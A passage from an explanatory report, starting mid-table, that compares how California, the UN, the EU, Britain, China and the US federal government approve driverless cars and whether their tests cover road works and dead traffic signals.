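| European Union | Vehicle approval, including tests | Demonstrated if the approval tests include them |
| Britain | Authorisation under a 2024 law | Depends on detailed rules |
| China | Outside laboratory tests from July 2027 | Demonstrated if the test scenarios include them |
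| United States, federal | No advance approval of driving ability | Neither |

California requires a light vehicle to complete 50,000 test miles with a backup driver before its maker can get a driverless permit, according to the Assembly. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* describes the requirement as 50,000 miles at each phase of testing. Companies must also submit a safety case covering hardware, software and operational readiness.

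Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety. A car that crashed five times as often as the human drivers in the IIHS study would have a 36 per cent chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. The requirement also does not specify road conditions, so those miles may include few awkward closures and no dead signals.

According to the California Public Utilities Commission, the DMV issues a deployment permit if the company has provided the required information and certifications and the DMV is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The DMV could ask for a work-zone demonstration as part of that judgement. But the Assembly's overview of the new rules describes no required test of road works or dead signals, and much of the new oversight applies after something has gone wrong.

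Since July, California police have been able to report traffic violations by driverless cars to the manufacturer, which must pass the notice to the DMV. The Assembly notes that the law sets no penalty for such a notice. In *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026), Koopman says that even a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company, so the effect depends on what the DMV does with the information.

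The United Nations adopted its first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and write a safety case. UN News (2026) adds that their test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility standards. This could help with road works, where a pass in simulation can be misleading if the simulated cones are unrealistically clean.

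The co-chair of the drafting group explained at a meeting recorded by GlobalAutoRegs that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. A company whose cars will meet road works should have to address them in its safety case, but an authority could accept the company's own evidence without watching a car drive past a row of cones.

**The European Union's** Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. It combines physical tests with checks of the manufacturer's documents and safety management. This comes closer to requiring a demonstration of safety than California's system does, but what an approval shows depends on which situations the tests include. An approval based on ordinary lane-keeping and obstacles would be little evidence that a vehicle can handle a lane closure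 with conflicting markings.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. A careful driver can handle a dead signal, so the standard seems to cover edge cases, but the Act does not list any road tests. Whether companies have to show that their cars can handle these cases will depend on how the authorities assess the cars.

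China's new national standard goes furthest towards outside testing because it has laboratories run confirmatory tests, although it doesn't apply until July 2027. Its common set of test scenarios could require cars to demonstrate that they can handle border conditions, but only if the set includes those conditions and the laboratories vary the layouts.

In the **United States**, no federal rule requires a car to demonstrate its driving ability before going driverless. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating self-driving cars, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A month later, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first national performance standards.

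Morrison told Stillman that NHTSA wants to identify "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure them, and to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends. These could include work zones and emergency scenes, but NHTSA was still preparing them in December. It had scheduled a workshop on automated driving for 1 and 2 December, according to The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

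In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws. If Congress approved it before NHTSA finished its driving tests, companies in the programme might avoid California's permit conditions without having to pass a federal test instead.
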